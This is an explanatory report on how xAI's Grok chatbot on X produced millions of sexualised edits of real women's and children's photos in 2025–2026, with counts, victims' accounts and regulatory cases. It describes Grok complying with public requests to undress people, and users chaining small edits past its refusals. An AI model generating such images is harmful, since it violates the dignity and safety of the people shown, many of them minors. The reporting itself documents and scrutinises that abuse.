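# Grok's sexualised images of women and minors, and the investigations that followed (2025–2026)

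## Grok, xAI and X before December 2025

In late December 2025 and the first weeks of January 2026, users of the social network X used the AI chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Grok posted many of the results publicly, often directly under the original picture. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) puts the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more. By 6 January governments around the world were objecting, according to the Associated Press report *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026). Regulators, prosecutors and people shown in the images have since brought cases in Europe and North America, and several Asian governments temporarily blocked Grok.

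Grok had been able to edit photographs in public replies for about eight months before that.

### Grok and the companies behind it

Grok is a chatbot. Users type a question or a request, and a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, generates the answer. The American company xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, released it that November and later added images and video. Musk had bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X, and xAI built Grok into the site. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), distinguished three ways of reaching it:

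| Way of reaching Grok | Who runs it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat function inside X | X Corp., the company that operates X | Only the user, unless the user shares a link |
| Grok reply account (@Grok on X) | xAI | Anyone who can see the thread |
| Standalone Grok (website and app) | xAI | Only the user, unless the user shares a link |

The Grok reply account is unusual because it publishes images as it makes them. xAI told the Commissioner that in many ways it is "like any other user account on X". A user tags it in a post or a reply, and it answers in the same thread. If the user has asked for a picture, everyone reading the thread can see it, quite possibly including the person it shows. Someone who makes an abusive image with standalone Grok still has to save it and post it somewhere.

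X also has a much larger audience than xAI. X Corp. reported about 8.8 million daily users in Canada as of April 2025, while xAI reported about 1.3 million there in February 2026.

The ownership of Grok and X affects which company has to answer for what. On 28 March 2025 xAI bought X Corp. in an all-stock deal that valued X at $33 billion. Legally, Grok's developer (X.AI LLC) and X's operator (X Corp.) became sister companies under one parent, X.AI Holdings Corp. On 2 February 2026, with investigations already open, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought that parent. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX's draft prospectus for selling shares to the public, uses "xAI" to mean the parent and all its subsidiaries, including X.

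xAI became SpaceXAI on 6 July 2026 (Gizmodo, 2026). In October, after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI", Musk renamed the company SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

The two operating companies remained separate legal entities through both mergers, and cases have involved one company or both. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its case about X, the platform. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, which built the model. The Canadian commissioner and Britain's data protection regulator proceeded against both. Most of these cases began before July 2026, and the developer appears as xAI in their documents.

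### Deepfakes, nudification and the legal terms

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording of a real person, made or altered with AI. Some regulators use the word more broadly, including a Canadian forum to which the Privacy Commissioner belongs, whose definition also covers fictional people and things. Nudification is one use of the technique, in which AI alters a photo of a clothed person to make them appear naked or nearly naked.

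A non-consensual intimate image is a sexual or nude picture of someone, created or shared without that person's consent. It can be a real photograph, such as one a former partner posts out of spite, or an image made with AI. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a person under 18, regardless of consent.

Legal definitions of these terms vary, most of all in how they treat AI-made pictures and clothing. Many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis or underwear, and a law that covers only nudity may not apply to them. In April 2026, Canadian MPs amended a pending criminal-law bill to cover AI-made and "nearly nude" images, but voted down a further proposal to include sexualised or humiliating settings such as transparent swimwear.

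### How xAI added photo editing

Grok got its first image generator in August 2024. It came from another company, Black Forest Labs, and worked only in the chat function inside X. In December 2024 xAI replaced it with its own model, Aurora, which it also added to standalone Grok. xAI advertised in *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) that Aurora could "directly edit user-provided images" and illustrated this with a photo of a cat redrawn as a cartoon.

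An image-editing model takes a photo and a written instruction and returns a new picture. Aurora converts both into small coded units called tokens, then predicts the tokens of the new picture one at a time, much as a language model predicts the next word. Diffusion, the older and more common method, starts from random noise instead (heise online, *xAI integrates new image generator Aurora into Grok*). With either method, the model can keep the face, room and lighting from the original photo and use patterns in its training data to fill in whatever the instruction changes. Aurora's training data included billions of examples from the internet. A nudified picture therefore shows a real person's face on a body the model has made up.

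In March 2025 xAI let the Grok reply account generate images from text, and about a month later it let the account edit existing ones. From then on, a user could have Grok alter a stranger's photo in the stranger's own thread. This step mattered most for later events but drew little notice. According to the Commissioner's chronology, xAI replaced Aurora everywhere in July with a stronger model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a face recognisable through an edit. This helped people retouching their own pictures, but it also made malicious edits look more convincingly like their victims. Grok could already do all this when X added an "Edit image" button to posted pictures in December 2025.

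### Deepfake abuse before Grok

People were using AI to put women's faces on pornographic footage by 2017. From about 2018, developers packaged the technique into apps that required no skill, and since 2023 some of these have appeared in Apple's and Google's app stores. Even so, Reuters reported that before Grok such tools were largely confined to niche websites and Telegram channels, and that users typically had to pay or make some effort (*Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women*, 2026).

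In January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. One post drew tens of millions of views before X removed it, and X then briefly blocked searches for her name. X hosted the images, but people had made them with other companies' tools.

Journalists differ on how much of a break the Grok images were. For Reuters, the novelty was that a user needed only a photo and a one-line public request. *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media, describes the images as an escalation of what X and most of the internet had long tolerated. Its writer had covered such images since before people called them deepfakes. Both accounts can be right, since Reuters is describing the tool, which xAI controlled, and 404 Media is describing the behaviour.

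### The first reports, May 2025

Within weeks of the reply account gaining photo editing, people were using it to undress women in photos. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, noticed users replying to women's photos by asking Grok to remove the clothes, and Grok posting edited images of the women in bikinis or lingerie in the same thread. Maiberg (2025) reported the finding for 404 Media on 6 May in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*.

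Grok stopped short of full nudity. In one exchange, it altered a woman's photo so that she seemed to be in her underwear, then refused a request for a nude of her, citing privacy and consent. Maiberg acknowledged that dedicated nudify apps usually go further, but thought Grok's version was particularly bad because it was so easy to access and because the altered picture often appeared as a reply to the woman's own post.

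According to Newcombe's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, the practice seems to have caught on first in Kenya and involved dozens of users at that point. Some of the pictures still spread widely. DUBAWA, a West African fact-checking organisation, found one with 121,700 views by 24 May (*How X users are exploiting Grok AI’s prompt to undress women*, 2025). When Phumzile Van Damme, a South African activist, asked Grok to explain itself, its reply cited "a gap in our safeguards" and mentioned a review of policies. The model generated that reply, so it is not evidence of what the company was doing. X did not answer 404 Media's questions.

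After the report, Grok began to answer such requests with a stock refusal, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. But by July, Spitfire News reported in *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?*, users were again tagging Grok under women's selfies and getting sexualised versions back, and a screenshot of one such case had 25 million views by X's count. It is unclear whether xAI had blocked only certain requests or had let the block lapse. Either way, by the summer of 2025 the company knew, or had every reason to know, that people were using its public account to make sexualised images of women.

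### The warnings

The best-known warning, *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), came on 14 August 2025, ten days after xAI launched Grok Imagine to the public with a "spicy" setting for sexual content. Fifteen consumer, privacy and child-safety groups signed it, led by the Consumer Federation of America. When the groups tested Grok Imagine on 11 August, it did not offer the spicy setting for real photos that users uploaded. But it did make nude videos from pictures it had generated itself, and users could get it to generate pictures resembling particular people. The groups warned that lifting the limit on real photos was "a small moderation choice" and "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes."

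They also set out legal grounds for action. By their count, 38 states had laws against AI-made non-consensual intimate images, and they argued that the product might also break consumer protection law and the federal law on children's online privacy. The mobile app's age check, for instance, asked for a year of birth with 2000 already filled in.

The groups addressed this letter to the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and federal prosecutors, and asked them to act, though accounts often treat it as a warning to xAI. On 5 January 2026 the federation wrote to these officials again, and *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (Winters, 2026) still urged them to open investigations.

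The groups predicted the outcome more accurately than how it would come about. They were watching the spicy setting and the restriction on uploaded photos. In the January letter, Winters wrote that xAI's choice to let its account on X undress people in public had become clear late the previous week. But the account had been editing strangers' photographs since about April 2025, and Maiberg had reported on it three months before the August letter. The limit the groups feared losing covered one setting in one product, and users could already sexualise real photos without that setting.

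Several experts told Reuters in January that the company had ignored warnings from civil society and child safety groups. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a watchdog group, recalled calling the image generator "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized". Dani Pinter of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation called the outcome "entirely predictable" and said that X should have removed abusive images from its training material and banned users who asked for illegal content. Both belong to organisations that signed the August letter, so they were partly defending their own predictions, but the letter's date supports their main point that the company had been warned.

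xAI had also put the danger in writing itself. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada obtained the company's privacy impact assessment for Grok, an internal study of the risks that a product poses to people's personal information. In it xAI noted that a model like Grok could generate photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. As mitigation it pointed to its safeguards and to a cap on requests from people who had not logged in, which would push abusers towards accounts that xAI could ban. It did not consider that large numbers of users might do this at once. Nor did it assess the reply account separately, reasoning that the account was only another means of access to services it had already studied. It rated the risk that Grok would periodically generate sexualised deepfakes as "low".

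## How users turned ordinary photos into sexualised images

### From posted photo to public reply

Users usually started with an ordinary photo that somebody had posted on X, such as a selfie or profile picture. A stranger replied to the post, tagged the Grok reply account and wrote a short instruction about the person's clothes. The account answered in the same thread with an altered copy, sometimes within seconds. Anyone reading the thread could then ask for further changes.

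Just before midnight on New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a 31-year-old musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo her fiancé had taken of her in a red dress, in bed with her black cat. The next day, among hundreds of likes, she saw notifications that users were asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini. She told Reuters she thought little of it because she assumed the chatbot would not comply. Soon nearly naked pictures of her were circulating on X. When she protested there, copycats asked Grok for more explicit ones.

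Most of the requests that Reuters counted on 2 January had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, which left women little time to save evidence of who had asked for pictures of them. Reuters did not say who had removed the requests.

Users often sexualised a photo by combining several small edits, many of which would look harmless on their own. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied public Grok conversations from 19 February to 27 March 2026, after xAI's first restrictions. They used an AI model to search about 50,000 conversations in which Grok had made an image, and a person checked those it flagged. That left 1,526 in which a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had produced one. Three quarters of these combined two or more kinds of change. Users most often asked for more revealing clothes (60%), a sexualised outfit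 (54%) or the removal of clothing (42%), and in a fifth of the conversations they asked for a different pose or viewing angle.

In all but 57 of the conversations, the user referred to the person in the picture as someone other than themselves. This makes consent unlikely in most cases, though it does not prove a lack of consent in any one of them.

### The "Edit image" button

X introduced the "Edit image" button on 23 and 24 December 2025. It worked on anybody's pictures. On X's website, the button appeared in the bottom right corner of a picture when a user moved the mouse over the picture. Clicking the button took the user to Grok's own site, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. There the user typed in a change and could download the new picture or post it on X.

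The new button mainly made an existing function easier to find. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025) notes that users of X's mobile app had been able to edit posted pictures with Grok since at least April, from a menu opened by pressing and holding the image. Roboin predicted that more people would use the function now that it was visible.

X turned the image-editing feature on for everyone, offered no way to opt out and did not notify people when somebody edited their pictures, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). Some users suggested posting photos as GIFs, which did not show the edit button but were lower in quality. Roboin's only suggestion was a profile note asking others not to edit. Neither measure would stop someone from saving a picture and uploading it to standalone Grok. Months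 later X added a setting to its iOS app that blocked Grok edits, but according to AI Productivity it was off by default and users had to turn it on for each photo.

X's terms of service gave the company a broad licence to modify what users posted and to pass that right on to others. A web developer writing for Roboin thought that users might therefore have agreed indirectly to such edits. The Privacy Commissioner later concluded that the companies needed express consent for sexualised edits, because people who post innocuous photos would not reasonably expect this use. X Corp. and xAI told the Commissioner that they had no process for obtaining this consent and that users bore primary responsibility for what they generated.

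Before X limited the reply account to paying subscribers on 8 January, the three routes compared as follows:

| Route | Who could use it | What it produced | Who could see the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok reply account | Any X user, free up to a daily limit | Altered pictures, typically in revealing or see-through clothes rather than fully nude | Everyone who could see the thread |
| "Edit image" button | Any X user | A picture altered on Grok's own site | Only the user, until they shared or posted it |
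| Standalone Grok | Anyone with an xAI account, which they could link to X, without a subscription | Altered pictures and videos, including photorealistic nudity | Only the user, until they shared or posted it |

Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports the free daily allowance on X. Standalone Grok produced the most explicit material and kept making nude images of real people after X restricted the reply account, according to press reports collected in Harrison Dupré's *Live Coverage* (2026) for the news site Futurism.

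The Privacy Commissioner found that the concerns arose primarily from the reply account, which could already edit photos before the button launched, but thought that the button had increased the risk. The button probably did so largely through publicity, by showing many users that Grok would alter a stranger's picture. Journalists often blamed the button for the whole episode. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), for example, traced the flood of complaints to the button's launch, which does fit the timing.

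### From late December to 8 January

The trend started slightly before the button appeared. Between 20 and 22 December, a growing number of users had Grok make pictures of scantily clad people and then turn the clothes transparent, according to an analysis by the newsletter Garbage Day that Harrison Dupré cites.

Artists and photographers were the first to object loudly when the button appeared. They did not want strangers altering their work, and some said they would stop posting on X. On 24 December, one user warned that family photos were now at risk too. The next day, Musk promoted the feature with a video of a user adding two children to a photo of a couple.

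Requests to undress women and girls rose sharply between 28 and 31 December. Users often asked for a small bikini first, and the threads then became more explicit. X Corp. and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that they learned of the problem and began investigating on 28 December.

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Conger and colleagues found that the reply account posted about 14 times as many images in the next nine days as in the nine days before. The button had been available for about a week of that earlier period, so its launch alone cannot account for the increase. Musk's posts are the most obvious trigger, although press coverage and users copying one another probably contributed.

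Users started with celebrities and within days moved on to people who were not famous. Even people who did not use X could be targeted, because some users uploaded photos from outside the platform to have Grok put the person in a bikini, according to PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women's Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026).

By 2 January, users were also having Grok depict real women as victims of sexual abuse or murder, according to Harrison Dupré. Hunter's *X users tell Grok to undress women and girls in photos* describes requests for black eyes and fearful expressions. Woman & Home's *Are you at risk of being 'digitally stripped'?* mentions bruises, blood and cigarette burns. Chan reported that Grok was still fulfilling requests for transparent swimwear on 6 January.

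On 7 January the outlet Decoherence Media reported that users were putting women in swastika bikinis, often with their arms raised in a Nazi-style salute. One of the women was a Jewish Holocaust survivor. An immigration agent killed a woman in Minneapolis the same day, and Grok put a bikini on an image of her body, according to Indicator.

Users were asking for transparent clothes before the bikini trend took off, and violent images were circulating within two days of Musk's post, so these dates do not show a steady progression from bikinis to Nazi symbols. The escalation is clearer within single threads, where users kept asking for more.

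Meanwhile, daily downloads of the Grok app rose 54% between 2 and 5 January, according to figures from the analytics firm Apptopia cited by Hunter. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier did not mention the images, and the figures do not show how much of the traffic came from them. On 8 January X restricted the reply account's image features to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images.

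### What the women said

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, learned about the pictures of her from a friend's text on Sunday 4 January. According to The American Bazaar, the first post she saw was a user asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She replied, tagging Grok, that she did not consent. By her account, Grok acknowledged this and replied that it would make no more such pictures of her, but other users kept asking for them and got them. The pictures "only got more explicit", she said in *Elon Musk ex Ashley St. Clair says she's considering legal action* (Nolan, 2026). One was made from a photo of her at 14, and another showed her almost naked, with her toddler's backpack in the background.

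X deleted some of the reported posts and replied that others broke no rules. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that after she spoke out, X removed her verified subscriber status without notice and did not refund her $8 monthly fee.

St. Clair was in a custody dispute with Musk at the time, so she was not a neutral witness about his company. But Nolan had seen examples of the fake images, and St. Clair's complaint about the reporting system is consistent with a 2024 audit of X cited by Fontana and colleagues. In that audit, reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints about such content got it removed quickly.

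Objecting in public could prompt more of these images. Yukari's objections led to more explicit pictures, and an Indian woman whom Deepfake Watch calls Nisha became a target only after she criticised the trend. A stranger used Grok to undress her in her profile picture, the only photo she had uploaded. X told her that the image did not violate its rules.

Several women said the pictures felt like an assault even though they were fake. Yukari described "feeling shame for a body that is not even mine" and wanting to hide from everyone. Daisy Dixon, a philosophy lecturer at Cardiff University, also wanted to hide, though she later felt mostly rage. "Someone has hijacked your digital body," she said in AFP's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026). The journalist Samantha Smith felt "dehumanized", and another journalist, Charlie Smith, wrote that a bikini picture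 left her feeling "violated & sad". Davies, a campaigner against online misogyny who became a target on New Year's Day, called it deepfake sexual abuse.

St. Clair's distress lasted as long as the tool remained available. "I am humiliated and feel like this nightmare will never stop," she wrote in a document attached to her lawsuit against xAI, which Newsday quoted. She also lived in fear of the people who looked at the pictures.

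She argued that the abuse was pushing women out of public debate. When supporters of Musk told her to log off if she did not like it, she replied that they could not say that and also call X the public square. The evidence that women were withdrawing consists of a few personal accounts, mostly from people with a public profile. Women who withdrew are less likely to have given interviews, so press reports are a poor guide to how many did.

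### What differed from earlier nudify apps

Nudify apps take more effort to use than Grok, though some people defended the trend by pointing out that the internet was already full of them. Fontana and colleagues break the older process into four steps: find a capable tool, obtain and upload a photo of the target, generate the fake in private, and publish it elsewhere.

With the reply account, users could do all of this in one free post. The tool was already on X, so they did not have to search for it, and the photo was usually there too. They also did not have to decide in private whether to publish the result, as they still did with the button and standalone Grok.

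The woman's friends, colleagues and followers might also see Grok's reply, whereas a picture on a deepfake forum reaches people who went looking for it. The reply showed anyone who saw it that the request had worked. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies online abuse, told Conger and colleagues that earlier nudifying tools "never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration" that Grok had on X.

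Such low barriers would likely attract casual users, and later data partly support this. About four in five of the 839 users who obtained sexualised images in Fontana and colleagues' sample appeared only once, although the sample will have missed some repeat requests. But the other 170 users accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active alone accounted for 20%.

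## How many images there were, and of whom

Conger and colleagues estimated for The New York Times that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X over nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) estimated 3 million over eleven days, including images of men and children. These are the two most thorough estimates, but neither covers pictures that people made in private with standalone Grok, which outsiders could not count.

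### The first counts

Outsiders could count images on X because the Grok reply account posted them in public. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), from the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, covers an early sample of 20,000 images that Grok made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. The sample was not filtered for content. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google AI model, classified each image by whether it showed a person, how old the person looked and whether they were in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. It labelled 53% of the images as minimal attire, and 81% of those showed women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found the same proportions, but a check that small could miss an error of several percentage points.

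In ten minutes around midday US Eastern time on 2 January, Reuters counted 102 requests for Grok to put people into bikinis. Most of the targets were young women, but a few were men and one was a monkey. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, together a little over a quarter of the requests. In some of the partial cases, it stripped women to their underwear but went no further. Reuters said it could not determine the full scale of the surge.

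A few days later Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies social media and deepfakes, analysed 24 hours of the account's images. Oh counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot reported that Oh calculated 85% of Grok's images overall were sexualised.

In *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research group, reports finding more than 1,600 requests for abusive images from a single hour on 7 January. Its analysts searched X for keywords, and they warned that this method introduces selection bias because it finds only requests that use the expected words.

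### Estimates for the whole surge

Conger and colleagues estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women from 31 December to 8 January, and described the estimate as conservative. They got the total number of images Grok posted in that period, 4.4 million, from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. To estimate the share that were sexualised, the journalists analysed 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January with two AI models, one to pick out images containing women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual. They then checked a selection by hand and put the share at 41% or more.

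CCDH used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. Its broad definition of "sexualised" covered any photorealistic image that showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. About 65% of the sample met that definition.

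Musk, who owns X, sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. But CCDH's total of 4.6 million images fits well with the Times's 4.4 million, since CCDH's period started two days earlier. CCDH and the Times disagree mainly about what share of the images to call sexualised.

| Who counted | Period | What they examined | Result |
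|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics (Bouchaud) | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | 53% showed someone in minimal attire |
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | 102 bikini requests | Grok complied fully with 21 and partly with 7 |
| Genevieve Oh (Bloomberg Law) | 24 hours in early January | Images from the reply account | About 6,700 suggestive or undressed images an hour |
| CIR | One hour on 7 January | Requests found by keyword | More than 1,600 requests, 72% about women |
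| The New York Times (Conger and colleagues) | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 of 4.4 million images | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| CCDH (Engadget) | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 of 4.6 million images | About 3 million sexualised images of women, men and children |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations with an image | About 3% contained a sexualised image of a real person that a user had asked for |

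### From a sample to a total

CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images it sampled as sexualised, a share of 0.65, according to its table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Multiplying that share by the full number of images, about 4.62 million before rounding, gives CCDH's estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images.

A different random sample would have given a slightly different share. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p in a random sample of n images is:

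1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a share of 65% in a sample of 20,000, the margin of error is about 0.66 percentage points. Applied to 4.62 million images, this is about 31,000 either way, so the total is between roughly 2.97 and 3.03 million.

The estimate for children is much less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in the sample (about 0.5%) and scaled this up to 23,338. The same formula gives a margin of error of about 4,500, for a range of roughly 18,800 to 27,900. Each image in the sample represents 231 on X, so if 20 of the 101 images showed adults, the estimate would fall by about 4,600, about as much as the margin of error.

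These margins cover only random sampling error. They hold only if the AI tool labelled every image correctly and the total of 4.62 million is right. If the tool was too strict or too lenient by five percentage points, CCDH's main estimate would be off by about 230,000 images, more than seven times the sampling margin. Published figures such as 3,002,712 are therefore far less precise than they look.

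### Checking the totals against the hourly rate

Oh's hourly rate can be used to roughly check the two estimates. At 6,700 an hour, Grok would have posted about 161,000 sexualised images a day. That comes to 1.45 million over nine days, compared with the Times's estimate of at least 1.8 million, and 1.77 million over eleven days, compared with CCDH's estimate of 3 million. These figures are reasonably close for a rate taken from a single day, and they make a total in the millions plausible.

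That closeness is partly luck. If Oh's 85% applies to the same 24 hours, Grok posted about 7,900 images an hour that day, sexual or not. The Times total averages 20,400 an hour. Oh apparently found far fewer images an hour than the Times did but classed a much larger proportion of them as sexual, and these differences partly cancel out. Oh may have collected only part of Grok's output, or Grok may have posted fewer images than usual that day.

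The counts of requests are lower still, and neither is a good basis for a total. Over a ten-minute period, Reuters counted 28 requests that Grok fully or partly granted, which amounts to 168 an hour, about a fortieth of Oh's rate. But Reuters counted only requests for bikinis, and did so a few days earlier. In one hour on 7 January, CIR found about a quarter as many requests as Oh found images in an average hour. Users normally had to ask for an image to get one, so CIR's keywords probably missed most of the requests.

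### Why the shares differ

Much of the disagreement between the estimates comes from counting different things. In AI Forensics' sample, 53% of images showed someone in minimal attire and 81% of those showed women, so about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire. That is close to the Times' 41%, although the two analyses used different AI models and their samples overlapped by only one day. CCDH's 65% also includes men, children, and people who were fully dressed but in sexual poses.

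These definitions can also include images that harmed nobody. CCDH did not look at what users had asked for, as Engadget points out, so its total combines altered photos of real people with images of people Grok invented from a text description. The total could also include people's own beach photos that they had only asked Grok to brighten. The data don't fully support MLex's headline, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), because CCDH did not establish how many of the images showed real people.

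Most of the images were probably edits of other people's photos, given how the trend worked. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that 95% were replies, 97.5% of them to someone else's post. However, these figures cover every kind of mention, including factual questions, and only about a quarter of the mentions were requests for images.

The reply account usually stopped short of full nudity, so most of the images counted as sexualised show bikinis, underwear or see-through clothing. Women whom strangers depicted this way may find little comfort in that distinction. None of the January counts gives a separate figure for nude images.

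Fontana and colleagues used the strictest definition, counting only pictures that a user had explicitly asked Grok to sexualise. Their AI model flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 conversations they analysed, and a human reviewer rejected 42% of those. The remaining conversations made up 3.05% of the total, or 2.94% without the few in which users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves.

That figure is not directly comparable with the 41% to 65% from January. xAI had restricted the reply account before Fontana and colleagues began collecting data, and AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) records a drop in the share of images showing people in minimal attire, from about half to under 10% by mid-January. The remaining difference could come from the stricter definition, further changes to Grok or changes in what people asked for. Fontana and colleagues also left out 1,436 conversations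 whose images they could no longer retrieve. If X had removed some of those images for breaking its rules, the true share was a little higher.

Human reviewers make mistakes as well. When three members of Fontana's team labelled the same 200 conversations, they agreed well but far from perfectly, differing over whether a picture showed a real person, whether the original and altered versions showed the same person, and whether the result was intimate. A single reviewer then checked all 2,643 flagged conversations, because the team wanted to limit how many people saw disturbing material. Another reviewer would probably have reached a slightly different number.

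### Women, men and private individuals

In every count, most of the targets were women. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in AI Forensics' sample, and Fontana and colleagues found almost the same share of feminine-presenting targets later in the winter. The women in AI Forensics' images also looked young, with a median apparent age of 22.5, compared with 31.5 for men, and 92% of the women looked under 30.

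In CIR's hour of data, 98% of the requests about women were sexual, compared with 66% of those about men. Users more often wanted men to look ridiculous, fat or feminine, or to resemble an ethnic stereotype. Because CIR searched for abusive requests, these percentages don't represent requests to Grok in general.

Most people who asked for images seem to have been men. Among requesters whose profile picture showed a face, software classed 83% as male, and a separate check of first names gave nearly the same result. But fewer than a third of the accounts showed a face, and men and women may not be equally willing to show one.

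It is much less clear how many of the targets were private individuals. Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6% of AI Forensics' images, and Bouchaud concluded that the overwhelming majority probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers. The most common public figures were Donald Trump, Elon Musk and famous footballers, so many of the images of them may not have been sexual. In Fontana and colleagues' data, which contains only sexualised images, private individuals made up 23% of the targets, celebrities 24% and content creators 25%. But the AI model that assigned these roles was right only 52% of the time when people checked it. It had only a few pictures and a profile to go on, and it often confused private individuals with content creators.

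### Images of children

AI Forensics found that 2% of Grok's images showed people who looked 18 or younger. This figure includes harmless images and people who looked 18, which is an adult age, so it doesn't measure how many images sexualised minors. In its later policy brief, AI Forensics added a footnote saying that the people counted were "not necessarily in minimal attire".

Bouchaud went through these images by hand, about 400 of the 20,000 (two per cent), and found 30 that showed girls or very young women in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. Some of the children in the wider group looked younger than five. Most of the other examples involved teenagers, usually girls, who had posted their own pictures and asked Grok for an innocent edit, such as showing them as a ballerina. Other users then replied with sexual requests.

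Those 30 images are 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of CCDH's 0.5%. Applied to 4.62 million images, AI Forensics' share would give about 7,000 sexualised images of young people instead of 23,000. The gap is too large to be due to chance if both samples were representative. Timing may explain part of it, because AI Forensics stopped collecting on 1 January, just as the surge began. CCDH also counted sexual poses regardless of clothing. It is safe to say that there were thousands of such images on X, but the estimate of 23,000 depends heavily on how well CCDH judged age.

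Age is hard to judge from a picture, and when few images show children, even a low error rate can distort the count. CCDH's sample contained nearly 12,900 sexualised images of adults. If an AI tool mistook one in a hundred of those adults for a child, it would add about 130 false cases, more than the 101 that CCDH reported. Mistaking children for adults would hide real cases. An edit can also change how old someone looks. For example, one picture was made from a photo of Ashley St. Clair at 14, and whether a researcher would have counted it as an image of a child depends on how old she looked in it. Reuters could not establish the ages of most of the women in its count.

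Neither count shows how many images would meet a legal definition of CSAM. On 8 January the Internet Watch Foundation, the British watchdog that identifies such material for the police, said it had found topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 on the dark web, allegedly made with Grok. It classed these images as criminal but had found no criminal images from Grok on X, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026).

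On 15 January, a week after the sampling period ended, 29% of the images of children that CCDH identified were still accessible in posts on X. Even after a post was gone, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open it, according to Engadget.

### Comparison with deepfake sites

MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Conger and colleagues took these figures from researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego. At Oh's rate, Grok posted 43,000 sexualised images in under seven hours.

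The comparison is fair on volume and speed, but otherwise it makes MrDeepFakes, which closed in 2025, look less harmful than it was. Its 43,000 items were explicit videos that people had built up into a permanent collection, while Grok mostly produced still pictures of people in very little clothing. No one has published a count of the different people in Grok's images, so it is not possible to say how many times more victims there were.

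### What outsiders could not count

Outsiders can see what people make with standalone Grok only when a user shares a link. Bouchaud reviewed about 1,200 such links archived since August 2025, of which around 800 still led to an image or video, according to WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X*. These images and videos included photorealistic sex acts, sexual violence, and videos of real celebrities and possibly of minors. AI Forensics later analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It reported suspected images of minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French hotline for such material.

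These collections show what standalone Grok could produce, but not how often people used it that way, because users choose which links to share and may be more likely to share extreme material. WIRED described the archived links as a "tiny snapshot" of how people had used Grok. CCDH scaled up a random sample from X to estimate a total, but doing the same with the 800 items would be meaningless because they were not randomly selected.

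Researchers also could not see pictures on X that users made in the private chat function, or that they made with the "Edit image" button but never posted. They may have missed posts that disappeared before they could collect them.

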